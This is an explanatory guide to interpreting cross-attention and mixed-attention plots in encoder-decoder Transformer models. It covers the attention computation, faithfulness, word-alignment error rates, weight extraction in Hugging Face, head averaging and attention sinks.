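# Reading cross-attention and mixed-attention plots in encoder-decoder models

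## What an attention plot of an encoder-decoder model shows

An encoder-decoder model is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, such as a German sentence into an English one or a recording into a transcript. The encoder reads the whole input and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each piece of it. The decoder writes the output piece by piece and uses those vectors at every step through a mechanism called attention, which gives each piece of the input a weight between zero and one. The weights are easy to extract and draw, so researchers and engineers often plot them as a heatmap and present it as an explanation of the output.

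Most current encoder-decoder models, including T5 and BART, follow the Transformer design, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

### One translation, token by token

A model might translate the German phrase *Danke für alles* as *Thank you for everything*. It first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. Common words usually stay whole, but rare names are often split. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) trained a German-English model that split the surname Burtone into three tokens. Here the three German words stay whole and are followed by an end-of-sentence token, so the encoder receives four tokens and returns four vectors.

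The decoder begins from a fixed start token and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it picks *Thank*, it then takes *Thank* as input, predicts *you*, and continues until it predicts an end-of-sentence token. The tokens already written at a given step are the target prefix. The model computes $P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$, where $x$ is the source, $y_{<t}$ is the target prefix and $y_t$ is the next token. Every prediction therefore depends on both the source and the target prefix, but a plot of attention to the source leaves out the prefix.

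The encoder and decoder are both stacks of layers, and the attention module in each layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. The original Transformer had six decoder layers with eight heads each. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's model had six layers with four heads each, so a single sentence pair produces 24 separate plots of attention to the source. A single attention plot of such a model therefore shows either one head or an average of several.

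### From the query to the layer's output

At output step $t$, one head uses the decoder's current state $s_t$ and the encoder's vector $e_j$ for each source token $j$ in the following computation.

1. The head multiplies $s_t$ by a learned matrix to get a query $q_t$. It multiplies each $e_j$ by two other learned matrices to get a key $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$.
2. It scores each source token by the dot product of the query with that token's key, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key.
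3. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_{t,j}$, which are positive and sum to one.
4. The head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, to get its result $z_t$.
5. An output projection, again a learned matrix, maps the results of all the heads back to the size of the decoder state, and the module adds them together.
6. The residual connection adds the old state $s_t$ to this sum. In the original design a normalisation step (LN below) then rescales the total.

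$$\alpha_{t,j}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_i \exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}\qquad z_t=\sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\,v_j$$

$$\text{output}_t=\mathrm{LN}\Big(s_t+b+\sum_h W_O^h z_t^h\Big)$$

The index $h$ runs over heads, $W_O^h$ is the part of the output projection that belongs to head $h$, and $b$ is a constant vector. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) write the module this way to separate what each head and each source token adds. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where the model learns very slowly. Their keys had 64 entries, so they divided by eight.

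The heatmap shows the attention weights $\alpha_{t,j}$, but not the raw scores, the value vectors, the output projection or the residual connection.

The softmax turns a head's scores into attention weights. Suppose that when the decoder is about to write *everything*, the scaled scores for *Danke*, *für*, *alles* and the end-of-sentence token are 0, 1, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72, 20.09 and 2.72, and dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.04, 0.10, 0.76 and 0.10. The weights would be the same if all four scores were ten points lower, so they show only how well each key matched the query relative to the other keys, not how well it matched in absolute terms. The weights also sum to 1 at every step, even when no source token is useful.

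### Rows and columns

Here is a complete plot for the example, with numbers in place of colours. The weights are again invented.

| Output token | *Danke* | *für* | *alles* | end of sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thank* | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *you* | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| *for* | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| *everything* | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| end of sentence | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

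Each row belongs to one output step and each column to one input token. This layout comes from the first plots of this type, which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) published in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Those plots are in greyscale, with black for zero and white for one. Many later plots reverse the colours, so it helps to check the scale first.

Every row sums to one, but with five output steps a column can total anything from zero to five. When source and target share a word order, a head that follows the translation produces a diagonal, and the weights leave that diagonal where the order differs. In one of Bahdanau and colleagues' examples, the model translated *European Economic Area* as *zone économique européenne*; the weights moved ahead to *Area* for *zone* and then back one word at a time. A vertical stripe means the head gave most of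 its weight to the same input token at every step.

Each column is labelled with a source token, but the vector behind it is the encoder's output at that position, which also contains information from the rest of the sentence. Ferrando and colleagues estimated that the token at a given position contributed 41% of the final encoder vector there in their German-English model, and a little above 47% in a larger multilingual model. Weight on the column *alles* is therefore weight on a vector to which *alles* probably contributed more than any other single token.

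### Three kinds of attention, and a mixture

A standard encoder-decoder Transformer has three kinds of attention, which differ in where the queries, keys and values come from. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) draws them as a square, a triangle and a rectangle.

Encoder self-attention takes its queries, keys and values from the source. Every source token can attend to every other, before or after it, so the plot is a full square with the source along both axes.

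Decoder self-attention takes its queries, keys and values from the output sequence. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, because the model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. This leaves half of the square plot empty, so the attention weights form a triangle.

Cross-attention takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output. Every output step can attend to every source token, which gives the full rectangle in the table above. Vaswani and colleagues called it encoder-decoder attention. *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* (2021) notes that the newer name distinguishes it from the self-attention in the encoder and decoder.

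Mixed attention combines decoder self-attention and cross-attention in one module. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) uses this design under the name "merged attention". The plot has a rectangle for the source tokens beside a triangle for the target prefix. A single softmax covers both, so each row sums to one across the two parts.

### Three questions to put to a plot

In the row for *everything*, 76% of the weight falls on *alles*. The weights fully specify where this head attended at this step.

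The information the head passed on depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Suppose the value vector of *alles* has length 0.1 and that of *für* has length 2. Then *alles* adds a vector of length 0.076 to the head's result and *für* adds one of length 0.2, although *alles* has more than seven times the weight. The heatmap would look the same whatever the lengths of the value vectors. Measures of contribution address this by working from the vectors themselves.

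The attention weights are an even less direct guide to what the prediction depended on. The head's result is combined with those of the other heads, the residual connection carries the decoder's own state past the whole module, and later layers transform the sum. A cross-attention plot also has no columns for the target prefix, so it cannot show the prefix's influence, which can be greater than the source's. Ferrando and Costa-jussà give the example of a translation containing *ladies and gentlemen*, where the prediction of *gentlemen* depended largely on the prefix, and on *ladies* in particular.

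Researchers use saliency maps and ablation to study what a prediction depends on. A saliency map scores each input element by how much the prediction depends on it. The scores can be computed from the gradient, which is the rate at which the predicted token's probability changes as the numbers in an input vector change, or by deleting an input token and recording how far the probability moves. Ablation removes or replaces a component's output, such as a whole head's, to see what changes. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) pruned heads from a translation Transformer in this way, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà cite the result as evidence that cross-attention is the most critical of the three kinds of attention.

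### Faithful or merely convincing

A heatmap is an exact record of the attention weights a head assigned, but as an explanation of a prediction it may be right or wrong about the model. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it matches what people expect. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often conflate the two, and a 2025 survey by Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, *Towards Transparent AI*, still uses both criteria to evaluate explanations of language models.

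Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with these heatmaps because highlighted content words signal a correct answer, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a testable claim about which parts of the input matter. One test is to erase the highlighted tokens and check whether the decision changes. They would hold attention to the same standard as any other method, a central point in the long dispute over whether attention is explanation. They also expect no method to pass every test, and ask instead how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or input.

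### How attention came to be read as word alignment

In translation, people expect a plot to show word alignment, the links between source words and the target words that translate them. Older statistical systems computed these links and built their phrase tables from them. The first neural encoder-decoder models didn't compute them, and encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, which worked badly on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues let the decoder draw on a separate vector for each source word. They called the scoring component an alignment model and described the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that target word $i$ "is aligned to, or translated from," source word $j$. According to *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022), their paper uses the word "attention" only three times and "alignment" more than twenty times.

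The reading suited that model fairly well. It was a recurrent network with one set of weights per output word, so a sentence pair had one plot. Bahdanau and colleagues also saw an advantage in using weights instead of hard links. To translate *the man* as *l'homme*, a system needs the word *man* to choose among *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'*, and their model spread its weight over both English words. This example fits the notion of alignment less well, because *man* helps determine the article but is not the word the article translates.

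The usual measure of agreement with human links is the alignment error rate (AER), from Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*. Annotators mark unambiguous links as sure and doubtful ones as possible; the set of possible links $P$ includes the set of sure links $S$. For a set $A$ of links read from a model,

$$\mathrm{AER}=1-\frac{|A\cap S|+|A\cap P|}{|A|+|S|}$$

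where the bars count links. Lower is better, and zero means that the model found every sure link and proposed nothing outside $P$.

In the table above, linking each of the four English words to the source word with the highest weight in its row gives *Thank–Danke*, *you–Danke*, *for–alles* and *everything–alles*. If the annotators marked *Thank–Danke*, *for–für* and *everything–alles* as sure and *you–Danke* as possible, two of the model's four links are in $S$ and three are in $P$, so the AER is $1-(2+3)/(4+3)$, or about 0.29. The one mistake, *for–alles*, links a function word to the content word after it, which is one of the error types that Ferrando and Costa-jussà list for real models.

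Real attention weights score poorly on this measure. Ferrando and colleagues report an AER of 47.7% for the raw cross-attention weights in the fifth layer of their six-layer German-English model, averaged over five training runs. Li's survey lists a better AER of 32.6% for another six-layer Transformer, and 18.7% for GIZA++, a statistical aligner from the early 2000s. The two Transformer figures may not be comparable, since Li prefers scores that combine both translation directions when they are available.

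A high AER still does not show that the weights are useless. AER compares a plot with human judgement, so it measures plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels to test faithfulness. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, concluded that in some cases attention differs from alignment and captures other useful information. In Li's account of their results, attention followed alignment more closely for nouns than for verbs, yet the model translated verbs more accurately on average.

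*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared the attention of recurrent translation models with the word links produced by a statistical aligner. In five of six language directions, the source word with the highest weight matched the aligner's choice between 72% and 78% of the time. For German to English, the match was only 14.9%, and every link in the plotted example appeared to be off by one position. The German-English model still translated well, and the paper gives no intuitive explanation for the shift.

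## Extracting the weights and choosing what to plot

To make a cross-attention plot, you run the model, collect the weights, match each row to an output token, choose a layer and a head, and draw the heatmap. An error at any step can still produce a plausible plot. The details below are for Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used Python library that includes T5, BART and many translation models.

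### Running the model

The user first chooses whether the decoder's target prefix comes from its own earlier output (free generation) or from an existing translation (teacher forcing). Li explains that researchers who extract word links typically use teacher forcing, because a model's own translation will most likely differ from the reference. Free generation is better for explaining an output that the model produced itself.

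With teacher forcing, it is a mistake to read a reference token as the model's own choice. In an example from Ferrando and Costa-jussà, the reference begins with *Commissioner*, but the model's preferred first word was *Mr*. Only the start token precedes the first word, so the weights at this step are the same under teacher forcing and free decoding, but a teacher-forced plot would label the row *Commissioner*. Once the two translations diverge, their prefixes differ, so the weights can differ too.

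### Collecting the weights

Fast attention code may not return the weights. FlashAttention, for instance, processes the input in small blocks and never stores the full table of weights. In the forum thread *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a user who wanted word timestamps from the speech recogniser Whisper found that neither of the faster options worked with the setting that returns weights. Loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` fixes this by selecting the plain implementation. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists the alternatives. Converted models can also fail without an error message. In *Incorrect Cross Attention Values from Generate Function of ORTModelForVision2Seq*, a user who had exported an image-to-text model received a tuple of `None` values instead of the weights.

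The library's `generate()` function returns cross-attention as nested tuples, as Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* describes. The outer tuple has one entry per generated token. Each entry is a tuple with one array per decoder layer, and each array has four dimensions: batch, heads, generated length and source length. The generated length is normally 1, because the library caches earlier steps and computes only the newest token. A single forward pass over a complete output returns one array per layer, with a row for each output step.

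The output formats of `generate()` and a forward pass are easy to confuse. In *Google T5 cross_attentions output*, a user compared the result of `generate()` with the documentation for a forward pass and could not tell that a dimension of size 8 was the number of heads.

Beam search keeps several partial translations, or beams, and extends the best-scoring ones at each step. The attention arrays have a slot for every beam, and a translation can move from one slot to another as the ranking changes. Someone who reads slot 0 throughout may therefore plot rows from several translations, most of which the model discarded. Hugging Face records the right slot for each token in `beam_indices`, but returns it only with `output_scores=True`. If the indices for a three-token output are 0, 3 and 1, the rows come from slot 0 at step one, slot 3 at step two and slot 1 at step three.

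The number of steps may not match the number of output tokens either. In another forum thread, *T5*, veritas2019 asked why there were more sets of weights than output tokens. The answer was that beam search can continue after the winning candidate is complete, because a discarded candidate can be longer.

A second pass avoids the tracing. The user lets beam search finish and then feeds the winning translation back to the model by teacher forcing:

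```python
model = AutoModelForSeq2SeqLM.from_pretrained(name, attn_implementation="eager")
best = model.generate(source_ids, num_beams=4)
out = model(input_ids=source_ids, decoder_input_ids=best[:, :-1],
            output_attentions=True)
plot = out.cross_attentions[layer][0, head]  # rows: steps; columns: source tokens
```

Decoder positions have no access to later tokens, so this pass reproduces the weights from generation, apart from small rounding differences.

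### Matching each row to a token

The choice of row labels alone can shift a Transformer plot by one position, producing the same pattern as in the German-English plot from *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. At the second step of *Thank you for everything*, the decoder takes in *Thank* and predicts *you*, so either token could label the row. The table in the previous section used the predicted token.

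The output sequence from `generate()` begins with the start token, which the decoder reads but never predicts. This is why a user in *What the tokens are cross attentions output for?* counted 35 output tokens but only 34 sets of weights. Pairing the first row of weights with the first token in the sequence labels each row with the token the decoder read at that step, while pairing it with the second token labels each row with the token it predicted.

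The choice has a large effect on AER. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) trained a German-English Transformer five times and read word links from the raw weights. The lowest average AER was 29.8 with fed-in labels, in the second layer, and 47.7 (quoted in the previous section) with predicted labels, in the fourth or fifth. Averaged over all layers, the error rates were almost identical, at 68.5 and 68.4, so fed-in labels help only in the right layer.

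Early layers suit fed-in labels because their queries mostly reflect the fed-in token. The decoder's state starts as that token's vector, which the residual connection carries forward. By the last layer, the state has to support a prediction of the next token, so later queries increasingly reflect that token.

*Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measured the change layer by layer in another six-layer German-English model, using fed-in labels and weights averaged over heads.

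| Decoder layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AER with fed-in labels | 31.5 | 22.7 | 20.9 | 55.7 | 80.5 | 81.5 |

With predicted labels, the fifth layer had an AER of 33.3. Chen and colleagues also trained small networks to recover tokens from the decoder's states. These networks identified the fed-in token more than 98% of the time at every layer, but the predicted token at most 83.5% of the time. The fed-in token can therefore still be recovered from late states, even though attention there no longer follows it.

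Reading predicted labels as word links is also logically flawed, because the model computes the weights before it picks the next token. If two translations share a prefix and then continue with different words, the row at that step is the same for both, even if the two words translate different parts of the source. At the next step, the chosen word is part of the prefix and can affect the weights.

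The forum thread *T5 cross-attention* shows that the right row labels depend on the layer. Its author paraphrased *I like drinking Fanta and Cola* and listed the input tokens with the most weight in each row of the last layer. The code labelled each row with the token fed into the decoder but presented that token as the predicted word. The row for the start token gave most weight to *I*, the word the model was about to write, and the other rows seemed to make little sense. The author blamed the shape of the array and rearranged it, although the original code had already selected the correct numbers. The next example used the first layer, which suits fed-in labels, instead of the last, and its row for *Belgium* gave most weight to *Belgium*.

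Fed-in labels are better for finding word links but less useful for explaining a prediction. Ferrando and Costa-jussà point out that these labels show which source token resembles a word the decoder has already read, and reveal less about how the source influenced the output. Predicted labels and later layers are better suited to explaining a prediction, despite the higher AER.

### What an average hides

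Because one sentence pair produces dozens of plots, people often average them. Suppose two heads have these weights when the decoder is about to write the first word of its translation of *Danke für alles*:

| | *Danke* | *für* | *alles* | end of sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Head B | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Head A fits a translation that starts with *Thank you*, and head B fits *For everything, thank you*. Their average looks like a single head that divides its attention almost equally between two words, which neither head does. An average can also peak on a token that doesn't have the highest weight in any individual head. If one head gives 0.5 to *Danke* and 0.4 to the end-of-sentence token, and another gives 0.5 to *für* and 0.4 to the end-of-sentence token, the end-of-sentence token has the highest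 average.

Heads in real models diverge in this way. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Diverse Translation by Manipulating Multi-Head Attention*, studied the last decoder layer of a Chinese-English model. For each of the eight heads at each step, they took the source word with the most weight, translated it, and looked up that translation's probability as the next word. On average, these translations were about as probable as the model's fifth-ranked candidate. Their geometric mean probability was around 0.5%, compared with about 55% for the top candidate, though this is still far higher than for a random word.

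After the model had written *he said:*, three heads attended to the Chinese words for *since*, *decline* and *exports* respectively. Sun and colleagues then copied one of these heads' weights to the other seven heads. Depending on which head they copied, the model continued with *since september last year*, *the decline in exports* or *exports have declined*. This is stronger evidence than the probabilities because it shows that differences between heads can change the word order of the output. However, the model had only two decoder layers, and the effect was less obvious in deeper decoders.

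In *A Closer Look at Transformer Attention for Multilingual Translation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a six-layer model they fine-tuned for six translation directions. They compared each head's highest-weighted source word with human word links, counting only content words. Heads in the early layers tracked the source of the fed-in word, and those in the later layers tracked the source of the next word. In the fifth layer, no single head gave the most weight to the next word's source more than 83% of the time, but at least one of the eight did so in 95% to 97% of cases. Fine-tuning tended to lower the accuracy of individual heads and raise that of the layer as a whole. They suggest that the heads cooperate by covering different possible word orders.

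The layer's high score is weak evidence that its heads cooperate, because at least one of eight heads will be right more often than a single head even if they don't divide the work. For German to English, the five best heads in that layer were right between 66% and 82% of the time. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would be right 99.9% of the time, which is more than the layer achieved. The fine-tuning result is more relevant, but most of the changes were only a point or two. Sun and colleagues' intervention is better evidence that heads represent alternatives.

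### Choosing layers and heads

Averaging over layers hurts alignment more than averaging over heads, because it combines layers whose attention aligns with the fed-in token and layers whose attention aligns with the next token. In Chen and colleagues' German-English model, averaging over layers raised the alignment error rate (AER) from 20.9 to 54.7 with fed-in labels and from 33.3 to 40.9 with predicted labels.

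Chen and colleagues also found a way to choose a layer without human-annotated word links. They trained one model from German to English and another from English to German, extracted links from every layer of both, and picked the pair of layers whose links agreed best. That pair was the third layer of each model, which also had the lowest AER on the human-annotated test set.

Within a layer, averaging the heads equally is reasonable for word links, and Chen and colleagues did this for their best raw-attention results. Ferrando and Costa-jussà weighted each head by how strongly its value vectors affected the predicted token's probability. This lowered the AER from 29.8 to 27.1 with fed-in labels, but only from 47.7 to 47.6 with predicted labels. They attribute the difference to early layers having more specialised heads. Some researchers also blank out the end-of-sentence column before picking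 the highest weight, which changes the links.

For questions about the next word, it is better to plot the heads of a late layer side by side. Showing only the tidiest head would be misleading, because a neat diagonal is not typical. In Zhang and colleagues' model, only 15 of the 48 cross-attention heads met the accuracy thresholds for following either the fed-in or the next word. A rule for choosing a head can also fail when the model is retrained. Kobayashi and colleagues selected the head that added the longest vectors on average, and its alignment error rate was between 23.6 and 25.7 in four of their five training runs but 77.5 in the fifth.

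In a fair procedure, the researcher sets the rule for choosing a head before anyone looks at the plots, then draws the example sentences at random. The caption should give the layer, the head, the labelling and the number of heads inspected.

### Drawing the heatmap

The colour scale can make the same weights look sharply different from each other or nearly uniform. Plotting software often stretches the colours from the lowest weight to the highest. If a head spreads its attention almost evenly over four tokens, with weights between 0.22 and 0.28, a difference of 0.06 then spans the full range from black to white. A fixed scale from zero to one avoids this problem and makes heads comparable.

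A fixed scale makes small weights hard to see on long inputs. With 200 source tokens, an even spread gives each token 0.005, and a token with ten times that weight is still almost invisible at 0.05. This matters especially for speech, where a recording may have hundreds of positions or more. A second plot on a logarithmic scale will show the small weights, but readers need the caption to identify the scale. Rescaling each row to its own maximum is riskier, because a nearly flat row then looks as focused as a sharp one.

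### Looking at more than one sentence

BertViz, an open-source tool, draws lines between tokens and can show every layer and head in a grid. For encoder-decoder models, it takes separate lists of source and output tokens. The T5 thread uses it to check the paraphrasing model. The grid makes it harder to overlook untidy heads, but it shows only one sentence pair at a time.

HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, shows how one attention head behaves across many inputs. The user picks a head from a scatter plot of summary measures, then browses text examples grouped by the head's maximum attention weight. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (*HeadVis*, 2026) used it to re-examine a head that earlier work had linked to measuring line width. The head did attend from one line break to the previous one, but it also connected the two tokens of years such as 1776 and the parts of long words. Another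 head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples with its strongest attention were multiple-choice questions.

Luger and colleagues also show why browsing needs a follow-up test. The examples they browsed suggested that the line-width head handled every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. A third head seemed to link places and people in no clear pattern, so they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, one of them foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. But many of the head's ordinary examples did not fit this description.

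The published HeadVis examples come from Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemma 3, both decoder-only models. Anthropic released the interface and a specification for connecting it to other models, but not the feature for entering custom sentences. Using it for cross-attention would therefore require some programming, including code to handle source and output tokens separately. A simpler substitute is to run a few hundred sentences through the model and record, for each head, how often its highest weight falls on the linked word, the end-of-sentence token or the same source position as in the previous row.

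## Heads that attend to the same input for every output

A same-input head gives most of its weight to the same input token at every output step, so its cross-attention plot has a vertical stripe instead of the diagonal most people expect. For *Danke für alles*, that token might be the end-of-sentence token.

The pattern is common. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, collected the cross-attention weights of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, on 1,000 English sentences translated into each of four African languages. The end-of-sentence token received 78% to 87% of the total weight across all layers, heads and output steps, while content words received 9% to 17%. For the total to reach even 78%, the end-of-sentence token must receive over half the weight in more than half of all rows.

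An attention sink is a token that draws a lot of weight without being relevant to the output. A stripe is often called an attention sink, but it shows only that a token receives high attention. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, their survey of more than 200 studies, that a token must also contribute little to count as a sink.

### What identical rows imply

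Suppose every row of a head's plot is identical, so that $\alpha_{t,j}=\alpha_j$ at every output step $t$. The encoder runs once per sentence, so the value vectors $v_j$ stay the same while the decoder writes. The head's result is then

$$z_t=\sum_j \alpha_j v_j = z \quad\text{for every } t,$$

and after the output projection the head adds the same vector, $W_O^h z$, at every step of that sentence. The query still changes from step to step, but it no longer affects the result.

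*Sentence Bottleneck Autoencoders from Transformer Language Models* (Montero, Pappas and Smith, 2021) derives the extreme case, in which the encoder compresses a sentence into a single vector and the decoder has to reconstruct the sentence from it. A softmax over one score always gives a weight of 1, so the queries have no effect and every step receives the same vector. To restore some variation between steps, the paper adds a gate, absent from standard cross-attention, that uses the query to rescale each entry of the vector.

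A head with identical rows therefore cannot explain on its own why the model wrote *for* at one step and *everything* at the next. The difference must come from the target prefix or from other heads.

The head may still influence every word. Suppose it sits in the last layer and its vector raises the score of *merci* by 2 at every step while leaving *thanks* unchanged (ignoring normalisation). The same vector then makes *merci* win at a step where *thanks* was ahead by 1, but not at a step where *thanks* was ahead by 5. If the head is in an earlier layer, the effect can vary even more, because later layers transform its contribution in ways that depend on the rest of the decoder's state.

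Rows in real plots are rarely identical, and small differences between them can matter. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) analyzes the case where the heavily attended token has a value vector close to zero. It covers the first token in decoder-only models, but the algebra also holds for cross-attention. If that token takes a weight of $a_t$, the head's result is roughly a weighted average of the other value vectors, multiplied by the remaining weight $1-a_t$. A drop in the stripe's weight from 0.90 to 0.80 is hard to see on a heatmap, but it doubles the remaining weight from 0.10 to 0.20, and so doubles the length of the head's result if the other tokens keep their relative weights.

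Deleting the stripe from the plot hides how much weight it held. Mutisya and Mugane recommend removing the columns for special tokens, language tags and punctuation, then rescaling each row to sum to one. If only two words remain, each with a weight of 0.05, both become 0.5, just as they would if they had started at 0.45. The filtered plot shows which words get the most weight in a head, but it should appear beside the raw one, as Mutisya and Mugane also advise.

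### One plot, two very different heads

Consider a row with weights of 0.05 and 0.05 on two words and 0.90 on the end token. Two heads could both produce this row and have different value vectors:

| | First word | Second word | End token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, both heads | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Value length, head A | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Weighted length, head A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
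| Value length, head B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted length, head B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.8 |

The plots for heads A and B are the same, but in head A, each word adds a vector more than five times as long as the end token's. In head B, the end token adds a vector 18 times as long as either word's.

The three vectors can point in different directions, so their sum can be shorter than their combined lengths. The length of Head A's result is at most 0.218 and could be close to zero. Head B's must be between 1.6 and 2.0. Whether either result is large depends on the output projection, which can stretch or shrink it, and on the length of the decoder state it is added to.

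### Constant across outputs or across sentences

A stripe in one plot shows that the weights hardly change from one output to the next within that sentence, but not what the head does in other sentences. In another sentence, the head might attend to a different token. It might also attend to the same token, such as the end-of-sentence token, but get a different vector from it, because the encoder has mixed in information from different words.

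Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, developed a way to separate what depends on position from what depends on the input. They split every encoder vector and every decoder state into three parts:

$$e_j=\mu_j+\chi(x_j)+\delta_j \qquad s_t=\mu'_t+\chi'(y_{t-1})+\delta'_t$$

The position-driven part $\mu_j$ is the average of the encoder vectors at position $j$ over many sentences. The input-driven part $\chi(x_j)$ is the average of the encoder vectors over every occurrence of the word $x_j$, after subtracting the position-driven part from each. The remainder $\delta_j$ is what is left of the encoder vector after subtracting both parts. The decoder's parts are defined the same way, with $y_{t-1}$ as the word fed into the decoder.

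In their simplest models, the attention score is the dot product $s_t\cdot e_j$, so the split turns it into a sum of nine terms. Only $\mu'_t\cdot\mu_j$ is completely independent of the words. If that term dominates, the head's plot is nearly the same for every sentence.

How much the position term dominated depended on the task. When the models replaced each input symbol with a fixed counterpart in the same order, the position term alone accounted for the attention. On a harder task, which turned commands such as *run twice* into sequences of actions, it still made up more than 77% of the highest scores. In English-French translation, none of the nine terms dominated. When the models sorted letters alphabetically, the position term was negligible, as expected when the right input can be anywhere.

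These were small models with one attention head and no self-attention, so the percentages may not carry over to a full Transformer. The position-driven pattern was also a diagonal, which was the same for every sentence but changed at every output. A stripe stays the same for every output and may or may not vary between sentences.

The split still helps in thinking about stripes. A stripe that always falls on the first column could come from position alone. A stripe on the end token is harder to explain that way, because the token is in column 5 of a five-token sentence and column 12 of a twelve-token one, and a term that depends only on position counted from the start cannot account for that change.

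Another way to test whether attention weights stay constant across sentences is to replace them with their averages over many inputs. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) did this in pretrained language models. Across six tasks, performance fell by only 8% on average, and replacing half of the attention matrices reduced it little or not at all. Performance fell more in the stronger models. The value vectors still vary with the input, so a head whose weights can be averaged without hurting performance could still deliver different information for each sentence.

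### The head is switched off

Because each row must sum to one, a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no source token is useful. Training can solve this by giving one token a value vector close to zero. The head then adds almost nothing when it attends to that token, which researchers call a no-op.

If this reading is right, the head's result vector will be short, and setting it to zero will barely change the predictions. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found some direct support for this in translation models, where the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop had a value vector of almost zero length. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports a related result in language models trained with an extra learned key that did not need to add anything to a head's result. The stripe moved from the first token to that key.

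The stripe is a mediocre guide to whether a head is inactive. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve scores for finding inactive heads in 14 decoder-only models. On average, they could set more than 12% of the heads to zero and keep accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, within about one percentage point of the original. The length of a head's output, relative to others in its layer, was the best score for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three for 13. Relying on attention to the first token would have missed inactive heads amounting to more than 7% on average. One reason is that a head can be inactive without a stripe if it spreads its attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors.

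A head can also be dormant on some inputs and active on others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2 that is dormant on Wikipedia text but active on GitHub text. A test of whether a head is useless should therefore include both the kind of sentence that produced the plot and other kinds.

A long value vector doesn't rule out this reading either. *Contribution Weights* (2026) proposes that a sink's vector may point away from the other tokens' vectors and cancel the small amounts they add. In the example above, suppose the two words' vectors point the same way and together add 0.20. An end token with a value vector of length 0.22 pointing the opposite way would cancel 0.198 of that, leaving 0.002. The head is then off because of the end token's vector, and deleting that vector alone would switch it on. Measuring the head's whole result is therefore better than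 measuring only the value vector under the stripe.

### The head supplies a fixed bias

In a neural network, a bias is a learned constant that a layer adds regardless of the input. A head could supply one by always attending to a token whose value vector is the same in every sentence and large enough to affect the model's output. Replacing the head's result with its average over many sentences would then not hurt the model's performance, but replacing it with zero would.

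*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found this pattern in models that have no encoder. In LLaMA2-7B, a few entries in the vectors of certain tokens are enormous, and later layers attend heavily to those tokens. The vectors that attention takes from them are nearly identical at every position and very similar across inputs. Setting the two largest entries to zero cut average accuracy on a set of tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their averages left it at 68.94%. Because the intervention affected every later layer, it shows that the model as a whole relies on the constant, but not that any particular head does.

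In another experiment, the same work added an explicit learned key and value to each head of GPT-2. The huge entries disappeared and the model performed equally well. This fits the idea that the ordinary model used input tokens to hold a bias.

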